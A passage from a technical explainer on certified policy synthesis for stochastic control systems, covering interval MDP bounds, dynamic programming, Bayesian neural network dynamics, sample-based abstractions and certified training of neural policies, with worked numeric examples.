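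An exact expression for the loss shows where it comes from:

$$
P(\pi^*)-P(\pi_{\text{cert}})=\text{gap}(\pi^*)-\text{gap}(\pi_{\text{cert}})-\big[L(\pi_{\text{cert}})-L(\pi^*)\big].
$$

For A and B this is $0.55-0.05-0.45=0.05$. The bracket is never negative, so the loss is at most the difference between the two gaps. A method that underestimated every policy by the same 0.3 would give poor guarantees but still find the truly best policy. A method can choose a worse policy when its bounds are tight for some kinds of behaviour and loose for others, as they are for short and long routes under the noise cutoff.

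The argument requires the best policy to be among those the search considers. If the search allows only one action per cell, for instance, $\pi^*$ means the best policy of that form, and a finer-grained one might do better. The search must also find the highest bound. If it stops at a policy whose bound is $\varepsilon$ lower, the possible loss grows by $\varepsilon$.

In practice, nobody knows $\pi^*$ or its true probability, so $\text{gap}(\pi^*)$ can't be calculated. An upper bound on what any policy could achieve can be used instead. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) run the recursion twice. The first run picks the best action against the least favourable transitions that the model allows, which gives the new policy and its lower bound. The second picks the best action with the most favourable transitions, which gives a limit that no policy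 can exceed. The true probabilities of the new policy and the best possible policy both lie between these two numbers. If they are 0.85 and 0.97, no other policy can improve on the new one by more than 0.12. Gracia and Lahijanian keep refining the grid until the difference is as small as the user wants. Dutreix and colleagues also compute a policy with the highest upper bound, but they use it only for comparison and never run it on the real system.

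A finer grid does not always bring the two numbers together. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that it does for set-valued Markov decision processes, but find no such guarantee for a common type of IMDP. They also note that finer grids can make bounds worse. Results are better for some systems with simpler noise. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) study ordinary neural networks with added Gaussian noise. They state that the error shrinks steadily as the cells do, so the policy is optimal in the limit. A finer grid alone can't achieve this for Wicker and colleagues' bound. The noise cutoff imposes a ceiling that does not depend on cell size, so $\eta$ would also have to approach 1.

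### When is the new policy provably safer?

Raising the bound from $L(\text{old})$ to $L(\text{new})$ doesn't prove that the new policy is safer, because the old one's true probability may lie well above its bound. A proof needs an upper bound $U(\text{old})$, a number that $P(\text{old})$ cannot exceed. If $L(\text{new})>U(\text{old})$, then

$$
P(\text{new})\;\ge\;L(\text{new})\;>\;U(\text{old})\;\ge\;P(\text{old}).
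$$

The same recursion gives an upper bound for a fixed policy when it uses the most favourable transitions. Equivalently, one can subtract the lowest possible probability of failure from 1, as *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) recommends for measuring the error in a policy's safety bound. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) proves that the real system's satisfaction probability lies between the lower and upper bounds when the controller follows a fixed IMDP policy.

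The fast and cautious policies from the three-state chain show how the test works with three steps allowed. As before, at each step the fast policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.55 and stays on the approach with probability at least 0.25. In the best case, the remaining 0.20 also goes to the goal. The robot then fails only if it stays on the approach for all three steps, which has probability $0.25^3\approx0.016$, so the upper bound is 0.984. For the cautious policy, suppose the minimum probabilities are 0.28 for reaching the goal and 0.66 for staying on the approach.

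| | Certified lower bound | True probability | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 0.722 | 0.834 | 0.984 |
| Cautious policy | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.713 |

The fast policy's lower bound is above the cautious policy's upper bound, so switching from cautious to fast is a proven improvement. The margin is small. If both limits for the cautious policy were 0.01 lower, its upper bound would be 0.725 and the proof would fail, although the true probabilities differ by 0.19. The test is demanding because it compares the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the old one, even if no single version of the real system could produce both.

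In the example with A and B, any valid upper bound for A is at least 0.95, so B's bound of 0.85 can never exceed it. Wicker and colleagues compute no upper bounds, so their evidence that synthesis improves the true probability comes from simulated runs.

### Telling a bad policy from a loose bound

Badings and colleagues' results show that a low bound reveals little about a policy. In one benchmark, a pendulum under Gaussian noise has to reach a small range of angles at low speed. They built the IMDP from different numbers of sampled transitions per cell and action, synthesised a policy each time and tested it in 1,000 simulated runs.

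| Samples per cell and action | Certified bound | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.967 |
| 100,000 | 0.622 | 1.000 |

The first two policies have the same bound, but one nearly always fails and the other nearly always succeeds. In another benchmark, a car that had to climb a hill had a bound of only 0.055 but reached the top in all 1,000 runs.

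A bound of zero can result from the way the model represents uncertainty. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) shows that a simple IMDP can give a bound of 0 over a large part of the state space, and that refining the grid eventually causes this problem. This happens because the intervals may allow a small probability of landing in almost any cell. With more cells, these small probabilities can add up to 1, and in the worst case the robot then lands in a cell with a bound of 0, whatever policy it follows.

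An upper bound can show whether a low lower bound comes from a bad policy or a loose calculation. If the bounds are 0.05 and 0.15, the policy is bad. If they are 0.05 and 0.99, the calculation is too loose to tell, and it makes sense to tighten it or try a policy that is easier to certify. Wicker and colleagues did the latter in a 2021 test with a simulated car on a zigzag course. They trained the policy to raise the lower bound, which made the certificate tighter.

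In their 2022 paper, Adams and colleagues use both bounds to sort starting states. With a required probability of 0.95, a state counts as "yes" if its lower bound is at least 0.95, "no" if its upper bound is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. In their main example, a car has to pass an obstacle and reach a target area. They start with a coarse grid and repeatedly split cells, prioritising those with a large difference between the bounds and very uncertain incoming transitions.

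As the grid became finer, many undecided states became "yes", but so did some of the "no" states. This can happen because Adams and colleagues compute the upper bound only for the current policy, so a "no" means that this policy cannot meet the requirement from that state. On the coarse grid, some lower bounds were too uninformative to guide the choice of action, and the finer grid led to a better policy. Showing that a task is impossible from some state requires the upper bound over all policies, as in Gracia and Lahijanian's second run.

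### Searching loosely, checking strictly

Theorem 1 holds for any policy, no matter how it was found. The search can therefore use rough estimates, random guesses or a simplified model of the robot, as long as a sound calculation certifies the final policy. A mistake in the search may lead to a worse policy with a lower bound, but it can't make that bound false, whereas a mistake in the certification can.

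Wicker and colleagues use this freedom. For the point-mass robot, their search tries 100 pairs of forces in each cell rather than all possible pairs, so it may miss the best one. When they train neural network policies, they expect the results to fall short of the best bound, and they note in the 2021 paper that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a max-cert policy. These limitations don't weaken the final policy's certificate.

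The score used in the search is not a certificate, however. If it comes from a random sample of network weights, it may be too high, and choosing the action with the best score makes an overestimate more likely. The final calculation must also use the exact policy that will run on the robot. If an engineer certifies a table of actions and then trains a small neural network to imitate it, the engineer must certify the network separately, because it may apply a slightly different force near an obstacle, which can change the outcome.

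The simplest form of synthesis is to train ten policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, certify each one and keep the one with the highest bound. If the bounds are mathematical proofs about a fixed model, they all hold at once, however many policies the engineer tried. Bounds that hold only with some statistical confidence need a correction for the number of attempts, unless the confidence statement already covers every policy.

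## How does dynamic programming find the policy with the highest bound?

Training ten policies and keeping the best leaves nearly all possible policies untried. Even a small table with 1,000 cells and 100 possible actions per cell can be filled in $100^{1000}$ ways for a single time step. Dynamic programming finds the best table without comparing whole policies. It works backwards from the deadline one time step at a time, choosing the action for each cell separately, so each time step needs only 100,000 action scores.

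### Choosing while working backwards

Suppose the robot in the three-state chain from before can choose between a fast and a cautious move at every step. The certified minimums are unchanged. A fast move has at least a 0.55 probability of reaching the goal and 0.25 of staying on the approach, and a cautious move has at least 0.28 and 0.66.

| Steps left | Bound if the next move is fast | Bound if the next move is cautious | Better choice |
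|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.280 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.643 | Fast |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.734 | Cautious |
| 4 | 0.733 | 0.764 | Cautious |

Each row uses the better bound from the row above. With three steps left, for example, a cautious move gives $0.28+0.66\times0.6875\approx0.734$. The best policy for a three-step run therefore makes one cautious move and then two fast ones. Its bound is higher than the 0.722 for always moving fast and the 0.587 for always moving cautiously. The best action in the same place can change with the number of steps left, so a policy may need a separate table for each time step.

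The new policy is slightly less safe than always moving fast. Its true probability of success is $0.30+0.68\times0.78\approx0.830$, compared with 0.834 for the fast policy. Dynamic programming raised the bound by 0.012 but lowered the true probability by 0.004, because it maximises $L(\pi)$ rather than $P(\pi)$.

### The recursion for a Bayesian neural network

In their Theorem 2, Wicker and colleagues apply this method to a grid of cells and a learned dynamics model. They divide the possible values of the bound into intervals with thresholds $0=v_0<v_1<\dots<v_{n_p}=1$. Let $R(q,k,u,i)$ be a certified minimum for the probability that action $u$, taken anywhere in cell $q$ at step $k$, leads to cells whose next bounds lie between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. For a safe cell outside the goal, the highest bound is then

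$$
K^*_k(q)=\max_{u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\,R(q,k,u,i).
$$

Goal cells keep the value 1. The sum multiplies each probability by the lower end of its interval, because cells in that group may have bounds that low.

Both the preprint and the journal version, Wicker, Laurenti and Patane (2024), print the upper end $v_i$ in this theorem. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their recursion for certifying a fixed policy uses the lower end, $v_{i-1}$. With thresholds 0, 0.5 and 1, the formula as printed would give every obstacle cell a value of 0.5 instead of 0. An action that was certain to cause a crash would then score about 0.48, even after applying the noise factor of 0.961.

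### Why one policy is best in every cell

Let $B_u(J)(q)$ be the bound on cell $q$ when the robot takes action $u$ and the cells at the next step have bounds $J$. If this calculation is *monotone*, meaning that raising any of the next bounds never lowers the result, then no policy $\pi$ has a higher bound than $K^*$ in any cell.

The proof works backwards from the deadline, where all policies have the same values. If $K^*_{k+1}$ is at least as high as $K^\pi_{k+1}$ in every cell, then

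$$
K^*_k(q)=\max_u B_u(K^*_{k+1})(q)\;\ge\;B_{\pi_k(q)}(K^*_{k+1})(q)\;\ge\;B_{\pi_k(q)}(K^\pi_{k+1})(q)=K^\pi_k(q).
$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum over actions is at least as high as the score of the action that $\pi$ takes. The second follows from monotonicity. A policy that takes the maximising action at every step attains $K^*$, so this single policy has the highest bound from every starting cell.

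The threshold version does not always have this property, because raising one cell's bound can lower the result. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and every weight vector leads to a box of next states touching two cells, with bounds of 0.6 and 0.8. Both bounds lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so the result is 0.5, ignoring noise. If a better action later in the run raises the second cell's bound to 0.95, the two cells fall into different intervals, the weights no longer belong to any group, and the result drops to 0. The rule of thumb that sets the threshold to the best nearby bound can fail in the same way, because improving one neighbouring cell raises the threshold that all the others must meet.

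The bound remains valid despite these drops, but they break the proof that choosing the best action at each step gives a max-cert policy. The proof works with a different score, which finds the lowest bound among the cells that each weight vector's box touches and averages these minimums over the posterior. This score is monotone because raising a cell's bound can never lower a minimum or an average. In the example, it is 0.6 both before and after the improvement. The score multiplied by the noise factor $\eta^n$ is also a valid lower bound, by the same argument as Theorem 1.

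With this score, a neural network policy that varies its action inside a cell cannot have a higher bound than the best table on the same grid. The box of next states has to cover every action the network might take in the cell. It therefore contains the box for any one of those actions, so the lowest bound in it cannot be higher.

### Algorithm 2

Wicker and colleagues use the averaging score in their search. Finding the best action exactly is a non-convex optimisation problem, in which a search can get stuck at an action that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They therefore try a grid of actions. For each cell and time step of the robot problem, Algorithm 2 works as follows.

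1. Divide the range of possible forces into 100 regions and take the midpoint of each.
2. For each of these 100 actions, draw 250 weight vectors from the posterior.
3. Pass the cell, the action and each weight vector through the network, and add the noise box.
4. Find the lowest bound among the cells that the resulting box touches.
5. Average the 250 results to get the action's score.
6. Keep the action with the highest score.

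A grid of 100 actions is fine enough for this robot. If the grid is ten by ten, neighbouring forces differ by 0.2, which changes the next velocity by 0.014. The velocity cells are 0.08 wide, so they make the prediction less precise by far more than the gaps between actions do. Even switching from full force in one direction to full force in the other changes the next velocity by only 0.14, less than the width of two cells. Many actions probably lead to the same cells and get nearly equal scores.

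For each cell, the algorithm starts with an action of zero force and a score of 0, and it changes the action only when it finds a strictly higher score. If every action in a cell scores 0, the robot therefore coasts. A coarse bound can give a score of 0 to every action throughout a region behind an obstacle, so the scores there provide no information about which way to steer.

Picking the best of many random scores can overstate the bound considerably. Suppose that under each of the 100 actions, half the posterior leads to cells with a bound of 1 and the other half to cells with a bound of 0. The correct score for every action is then 0.5. An average over 250 random draws has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the highest of 100 such averages will typically be about 0.58. If the algorithm passed that figure back to the previous time step, it would choose among inflated scores again, and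 the errors would build up.

When the posterior is a finite list, the program can choose an action from random draws and then run that one action through the whole list, which takes little computation. In the simplest layout, the robot's dynamics model has 500 equally likely weight vectors. The resulting average is exact for this posterior, and multiplying it by the noise factor $\eta^n$ gives a certified bound. Algorithm 2 as printed leaves out this factor. The omission does not affect the choice of action, because the factor is the same for every action, but it could explain the published averages that exceed the theoretical ceiling, if those averages came directly from the scores.

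The certification should also score actions the same way as the search. Suppose there are five equally likely weight vectors. Under action A they lead to lowest bounds of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, and under action B they all lead to 0.6. The averages are 0.54 and 0.60, so the search picks B. Algorithm 1, with a threshold of 0.9, would also give A a bound of 0.54, but it would give B a bound of 0 because none of B's boxes meets the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 for this cell would restore B's bound.

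Wicker and colleagues more than tripled the average certified bound with this search in each of the three obstacle layouts. But the grid of actions becomes impractical when a system has many controls. Ten values for each of six forces would mean a million actions per cell.

### Interval Markov decision processes

Most other methods separate the search into two stages. They first replace the continuous system with an IMDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and then run dynamic programming on that finite model. The policy picks the action, and an imaginary opponent, called the *adversary*, picks the probabilities within these intervals that make success least likely:

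$$
K_k(q)=\max_a\ \min_{p}\ \sum_{q'}p(q')\,K_{k+1}(q').
$$

The minimum is over all $p$ whose entries lie within the intervals for cell $q$ and action $a$ and sum to 1. The calculation is monotone, so the earlier proof applies here.

The adversary's step is easy to compute. Suppose an action can lead to three cells with bounds of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the intervals for their probabilities are [0.3, 0.6], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4]. First give each cell its minimum, which uses up 0.6 and leaves 0.4 to distribute. Then fill the cells in order, starting with the worst. The third cell can take another 0.3 before it reaches its maximum of 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the second cell. The probabilities are now 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the worst-case value is

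$$
0.3\times1+0.3\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.45.
$$

Filling the cells in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.75.

This pessimistic rule can choose differently from one that uses average estimates. Suppose action A reaches the goal with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action B with a probability between 0.7 and 0.75. The pessimistic rule picks B because its lower bound is higher, while a rule that compares midpoints picks A, by 0.75 to 0.725. Someone who wants the best guess may reasonably prefer A, but only B guarantees a probability of at least 0.7. If A's true probability were 0.9, choosing B would reduce the chance of reaching the goal by at least 0.15.

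The adversary can also choose separately in each cell, so its combined choices are often worse than any real system could produce. Suppose a floor is either waxed or dry, and a robot has to cross two cells. On a waxed floor it crosses the first safely with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. On a dry floor the probabilities are swapped, so the robot's chance of crossing both is 0.54 either way. In the IMDP, both cells have the interval [0.6, 0.9], so the adversary can pick 0.6 twice, which gives a bound of 0.36. A model that tracked the floor's condition would avoid this overly low bound, but the choices in different cells would then depend on one another and the simple backward calculation would no longer work.

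If the specification has no time limit, the program repeats the backward step until the bounds stop rising, a method called *robust value iteration*. In the three-state chain, the best bound rises from 0.734 with three steps to 0.819 with ten, and approaches 0.824. Each intermediate value is a valid lower bound, since extra time can't reduce the chance of reaching the goal.

### Turning a continuous system into intervals

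Adams and colleagues build an IMDP for systems whose dynamics model is an ordinary neural network plus Gaussian noise. Their robot chooses from a finite set of actions, each with its own network. They change the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction and has a standard deviation of 1. For each cell and action, they then bound the network from above and below with linear functions. A linear function reaches its extreme values over a cell at the cell's corners, so checking the corners is enough to find a region that contains every possible next state before noise is added.

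Noise then spreads the next state around some point $z$ in that region. If a target cell extends from $a_l$ to $b_l$ in coordinate $l$, the probability of landing in it is

$$
g(z)=\prod_{l=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(b_l-z_l)-\Phi(a_l-z_l)\big].
$$

This probability is highest when $z$ is closest to the centre of the target cell, and lowest when $z$ is farthest from it. In one dimension, suppose the target cell runs from 1 to 2 and $z$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2. The point closest to the centre is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.367, and the farthest is 0.5, which gives 0.242. The interval for this transition is therefore [0.242, 0.367]. A single extra state stands for everything outside the grid, and a run that enters it counts as a failure.

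This method integrates the noise over every cell, so it needs no noise cutoff and has no ceiling like $\eta^{nm}$. However, it uses only the single set of network weights that best fits the data. The intervals therefore cover the error from dividing the space into cells and from bounding the network, but not the possibility that training produced the wrong network.

The bound carries over to the continuous system because the true probabilities are always among the adversary's options. Let $T(q'\mid x)$ be the true probability of moving from state $x$ to cell $q'$ under the action that the policy assigns to cell $q$. For every $x$ in $q$,

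$$
V_k(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{q'}T(q'\mid x)\,K_{k+1}(q')\;\ge\;\min_{p}\sum_{q'}p(q')\,K_{k+1}(q')=K_k(q).
$$

The first inequality replaces the true value at each next state with the bound for its cell. The second replaces the true probabilities with the worst ones in the intervals. To use the policy, the robot finds the cell that contains its current state and takes the action stored there. Cells must not cross the edge of the goal or an obstacle, because each cell has only one label.

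Adams and colleagues tested the method on three systems. In the overtaking task, where a car has to pass an obstacle, seven actions switch between feedback controllers that steer the car towards different headings. The final grid had about 10,000 cells, a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed. Its cells were large in the open and small near the corners of the obstacle. The largest test had five state variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With about 15,000 cells, the method showed that the robot would either almost always succeed or almost always fail from much of the state space.

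The other test required the system to visit two target regions while avoiding obstacles. The best action in a cell depends on which targets the system has already visited, so the program has to include this history in the state. Each cell appears once for every stage of the task, and the backward calculation is otherwise the same. Reach-avoid is the simplest case, since its only stages are "still going", "succeeded" and "failed".

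### When the noise is known only from samples

Real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, may not be Gaussian. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) treats systems with known linear dynamics and an unknown noise distribution. Its method also removes the spread of next states from different points in the same cell, which is a problem for the other methods.

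They assign each cell a target point, usually the centre of another cell, instead of one fixed force. The controller then uses the exact current state to calculate the force that would bring the system to that point if there were no noise. Suppose a cart moves by $u$ in each step, with $u$ between −1 and 1, and its cell runs from 0 to 0.4. To aim for 1.0, it needs $u=1$ from the left edge and $u=0.6$ from the right edge. Both are within the limits, so this target is available in the cell. A target of 1.2 is unavailable because the cart cannot reach it from the left edge. When a target is available, every state in the cell has the same distribution of next states, the target point plus noise, so using a grid loses no information about the probabilities.

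This works only if the controls are strong enough compared with the size of the cells. A drone's motor can't set its position and velocity independently in a single step, so Badings and colleagues combine two time steps and choose both forces together. The combined model checks for collisions only at every second step. Wicker and colleagues' point-mass robot would also need two steps combined, but its forces are too weak for their grid. Over two steps, states from one cell spread 0.074 apart in position along each axis, while the forces can correct only 0.049, so the method would require smaller velocity cells.

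Badings and colleagues find the intervals by collecting $N$ samples of the noise, shifting them to each target point and counting how many land in each cell. A formula based on the binomial distribution turns each count into an interval. If all 100 samples land in a cell and the allowed error probability for that interval is 0.01, the interval is [0.906, 1]. If all 3,200 samples do, it is [0.996, 1]. If the bound does not reach the required level, the program doubles the number of samples and tries again. It stops early if the best-case probability is also too low, since more samples would be very unlikely to help.

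The method is less cautious when no sample lands in a cell. It then assumes that the probability of reaching that cell is 0, although its formula would allow up to 0.094 for 100 samples. An obstacle that the sampled gusts missed would therefore look unreachable.

They tested the intervals on a simulated drone that has to reach a goal area within 64 steps in turbulence, in a space divided into 25,515 cells. They compared the IMDP with an ordinary model that treated the observed frequencies as exact, and ran each resulting controller 10,000 times. The ordinary model predicted a much higher success probability than its controller achieved. The IMDP's bounds stayed below the simulated success rates, and with 3,200 or more samples the bounds exceeded the required 0.75. Under the IMDP's policy, the drone took a short, narrow route in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence.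 The experiment supports the pessimistic rule but is not a proof, because an error probability of 0.01 for each of so many intervals leaves no useful confidence that all of them are correct.

They chose a much stricter setting for a satellite that has to dock with another while avoiding a third. To get 95% confidence in the whole model, they allowed each interval an error probability of less than one in 100 million. This reduces precision surprisingly little. If all 3,200 samples land in the same cell, the lower end of the interval is still 0.991. The policy had a certified bound of 0.56 and succeeded in 74% of simulated runs.

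The satellite's six state variables led to 158,125 cells and 339 million possible transitions. Badings and colleagues made the search manageable by merging cells at each time step. The backward step uses only the bounds of the next cells, so two cells with the same bound are interchangeable as destinations. The team grouped cells whose bounds were within 0.01 of each other and gave each group its lowest bound. This lowers the bound by less than 0.01 per step, or less than 0.08 over the eight combined steps of the docking task. With 20,000 noise samples, the search ran out of memory without merging but finished with it.

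### When the dynamics are unknown too

DARSY, the 2026 software tool by Badings and colleagues, requires a *Lipschitz constant* $L$ and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It does not need a formula for the dynamics or a noise distribution. The constant limits how quickly nearby runs can separate, so if two runs start a distance $d$ apart and have the same action and noise, their next states are at most $L\,d$ apart.

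The constant allows conclusions about a whole cell from a limited number of simulated transitions. Suppose $L=1.2$ and every state in a cell is within 0.1 of the sampled starting point. The same noise would then carry them all to within 0.12 of the sampled result. A result 0.15 inside a target cell is therefore a certain hit from anywhere in the starting cell, while one only 0.05 inside is just a possible hit. If 700 of 1,000 results are certain hits and 800 are at least possible hits, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.83 at 99% confidence. More samples would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but only smaller cells or a smaller $L$ could close the gap between 0.7 and 0.8.

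The guarantee depends on $L$ being large enough. Badings and colleagues suggest getting $L$ from expert knowledge or from a worst-case analysis of a model with unknown parameters. Estimating it from data requires further assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are, because no finite set of samples can rule out a sudden change in behaviour between two sampled states, such as an unseen patch of ice.

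The way the search works may also explain why, in the pendulum benchmark, more samples turned a failing policy into a successful one while the reported certified bound stayed at zero. If every action has a worst-case score of exactly 0, the search chooses between them arbitrarily. With more samples, the scores may have become slightly positive, too small to show at three decimal places but large enough to rank the actions correctly.

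### Tighter models than plain intervals

Separate intervals for each cell give the adversary more freedom than the data justify. Suppose half of all simulated results land near the border between cells A and B, and the other half near the border between C and D. The bounds of the four cells are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. No result is certain to be in any one cell, so each cell has the interval [0, 0.5], ignoring sampling error. The adversary can then put half the probability on A and half on B, which gives a bound of 0.15, even though the robot ends up in C or D half the time.

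DARSY can keep this information in a *two-layer IMDP*, which also has intervals for blocks of cells. A result near the border between A and B is a certain hit for the block that contains them both. With a probability of 0.5 for each block, the worst case is

$$
0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.8=0.45,
$$

three times the bound from the plain IMDP. The benefit depends on how the designer groups the cells. If the blocks were A with D and B with C, results near the two borders would be certain hits for neither block, and the bound would fall back to 0.15.

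The extra layer matters most on fine grids, where many results lie close to a border and the lower ends of the cell intervals shrink towards 0. Algorithm 2's averaging score avoids the same loss by taking the worst cell for each sampled network separately. If one network predicts A or B and another predicts C or D, the score is also 0.45.

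## How can a neural network policy be trained to raise the bound?

Filling in a table of actions takes about $t^{c}\,N\,m^{n}$ score calculations, where $t$ is the number of values tried for each of $c$ controls, $m$ is the number of cells along each of $n$ state coordinates and $N$ is the number of time steps. Each extra control multiplies the work by $t$, and each extra state coordinate multiplies it by $m$. The table also becomes large. In the simplest obstacle layout, the robot's initial policy had $35\times35\times5\times5=30{,}625$ cells with two forces in each. The neural policies that Wicker and colleagues train have one hidden layer of 36 units, so the policy for this robot has only 254 weights and biases.

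A neural network removes the factor $t^{c}$, because training adjusts the actions gradually instead of trying every combination. This lets it handle more controls, which is the reason to use one. The factor $m^{n}$ remains, since certification still has to visit every cell. A higher bound isn't guaranteed either, because under the averaging score the best table on the same grid does at least as well.

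### Following the gradient of the bound

In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues start from a network trained by ordinary model-based reinforcement learning and adjust its weights $\theta$ to increase both the reward and the certified bound. One way to write such an objective is

$$
J(\theta)=r(\theta)+\lambda\,L(\pi_\theta),
$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the bound counts. For starting states near the goal, the average bound rose from 0.44 to 0.96 for the point-mass robot, from 0.79 to 0.86 for the car and from 0.67 to 0.97 for the hovercraft.

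Training needs the gradient of the objective, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the objective. Bound propagation uses only products, sums, activation functions, minimums and maximums. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, can therefore compute how the edges of the next-state box move when a policy weight changes.

Suppose a cart is in a cell from 0.40 to 0.50 and the goal runs from 1.0 to 1.4. The policy applies a constant force $\theta$, which moves the cart by $w\theta$, and the weight box allows any $w$ from 0.9 to 1.1. Without noise, the next position lies between $0.40+0.9\,\theta$ and $0.50+1.1\,\theta$. At $\theta=0.6$, this interval runs from 0.94 to 1.16, so its left edge is 0.06 short of the goal. Each unit of force moves the left edge by 0.9, so raising $\theta$ to 0.67 brings the whole interval into the goal.

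Wicker and colleagues describe the bound as differentiable, but Algorithm 1 accepts or rejects whole weight boxes, so its result is a step function. For the cart, the bound is 0 when $\theta$ is below 0.667, equals the probability of the weight box up to 0.818, and is 0 above that. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it is undefined. With 500 posterior samples, there are many small steps instead of one large one, but the slope between them is still zero. The averaging score has the same problem, because it changes only when a box starts or stops touching a cell.

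Gradient training therefore needs a substitute that changes smoothly, such as the amount by which the box misses the goal (0.06 here). The 2021 paper gives no formula for such a substitute, but the 2023 version does.

### One network per time step

In the 2023 scheme, Wicker and colleagues train a separate network for each time step, working backwards from the deadline. When they train the network for step $k$, the bounds $K_{k+1}$ are already fixed. They pick a threshold $p_t$ and call a cell good if its bound at step $k+1$ is at least $p_t$, bad if it is at most $1-p_t$, and neutral otherwise. With $p_t=0.8$, good cells have bounds of 0.8 or more and bad cells have bounds of 0.2 or less.

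Let $d_A$ be the distance from the predicted next state to the nearest good cell, and $d_R$ the distance to the nearest bad cell. The loss, which training normally makes as small as possible, appears in the paper as

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,d_A+(1-\alpha)\,d_R,\qquad \alpha=0.25.
$$

The stated aim is to move the robot towards good cells and away from bad ones, but gradient descent on this formula would do the opposite and steer it into the obstacle. If the predicted state is 0.1 from a good cell and 0.3 from a bad one, the loss is $-0.025+0.225=0.2$. If it is 0.3 from the good cell and 0.1 from the bad one, the loss falls to 0.

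Maximising the formula would fix this but create another problem. To make the policy robust, Wicker and colleagues replace the loss at a state by its maximum over a small neighbourhood. This is the worst case only if a high loss is bad. The simplest correction is to reverse both signs,

$$
\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,d_A-(1-\alpha)\,d_R,
$$

and minimise the result, which also makes the maximum pick out the worst nearby state. The printed formula also adds up the predictions of the sampled dynamics networks where it should average them. Ten predictions near position 1 would otherwise count as a robot at position 10. These are probably misprints, since the trained policies did improve, but anyone who reimplements the method should correct them.

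The corrected loss has a slope even where every bound is 0, because goal cells always have the value 1 and so there is always a good cell to measure the distance to. The network therefore still gets a direction behind an obstacle, where the table search leaves the robot coasting. That direction may be poor, because the distance is measured in a straight line that can run through the obstacle. The robot may then learn to stop in front of the obstacle, where the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the bad cells cancel out.

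A low loss doesn't guarantee a high bound. If half the sampled networks predict a bad cell on the left and half predict a bad cell on the right, their average prediction may lie in a good cell between them. The loss is then low, but the averaging score of Algorithm 2, which checks each network separately, may be close to 0. With $\alpha=0.25$, moving away from bad cells counts three times as much as moving towards good ones, so leaving a good cell for a neutral one further from the obstacle can reduce the loss.

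Each network starts from the weights of the network for the following time step. Mistakes also carry over to earlier steps. If the network for step $k+1$ misses a good action in some cell, that cell's bound falls, and the networks for all earlier steps have fewer good cells to steer towards. This is one reason the scheme, like the 2021 version, may not find a max-cert policy. Another is that gradient descent can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would have a much higher bound.

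Wicker and colleagues tested the neural scheme on a 12-dimensional version of the robot problem, with a neighbourhood radius of 0.025. The trained policy had a much higher bound than the initial one. But they tested only one step at a time, with an intermediate goal that moved ahead of the robot, because a grid over the whole state space would have been too large. The large improvements in the three obstacle layouts came from the table search, so they are not evidence that the neural scheme works over many steps.

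### Why looser bounds can train better

In image classification, training with a tighter bounding method often fails to improve certification, even if the method gives better certificates for a network that is already trained. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network on handwritten digits with five bounding methods. For each method, they counted the test images for which it could prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not change the network's answer. They measured tightness separately on a network with ordinary training, and higher numbers mean tighter bounds.

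| Bounding method | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Interval bound propagation, the simple method from the robot experiments, gives the loosest bounds but did best. CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, gives the tightest, and the other three methods fall in between.

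hBox, one of the tight methods, is never looser than interval bound propagation, so it certifies every image that the interval method certifies. If training always found the best weights, hBox would do at least as well. The problem must therefore lie in how training searches for those weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes.

One problem is discontinuity, where the bound jumps as the network's weights change. For example, suppose a network outputs $\max(x+w,0)+1$, where the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts $w$. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is exactly 1. CROWN gives this value when $w\le0$, but for $w$ just above 0 it switches to a different linear bound and returns $w$ instead. At $w=0.01$ the bound is 0.01 and its slope is positive, so gradient ascent increases $w$, although decreasing $w$ by 0.01 would raise the bound to 1.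 Interval bound propagation gives 1 throughout this range.

The other cause is *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If all first-layer weights move together along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN and DeepZ bounds change as ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, the upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is $6M^2$, or 60,000 with 100 neurons per layer. Such functions can have many local peaks where gradient training gets stuck.

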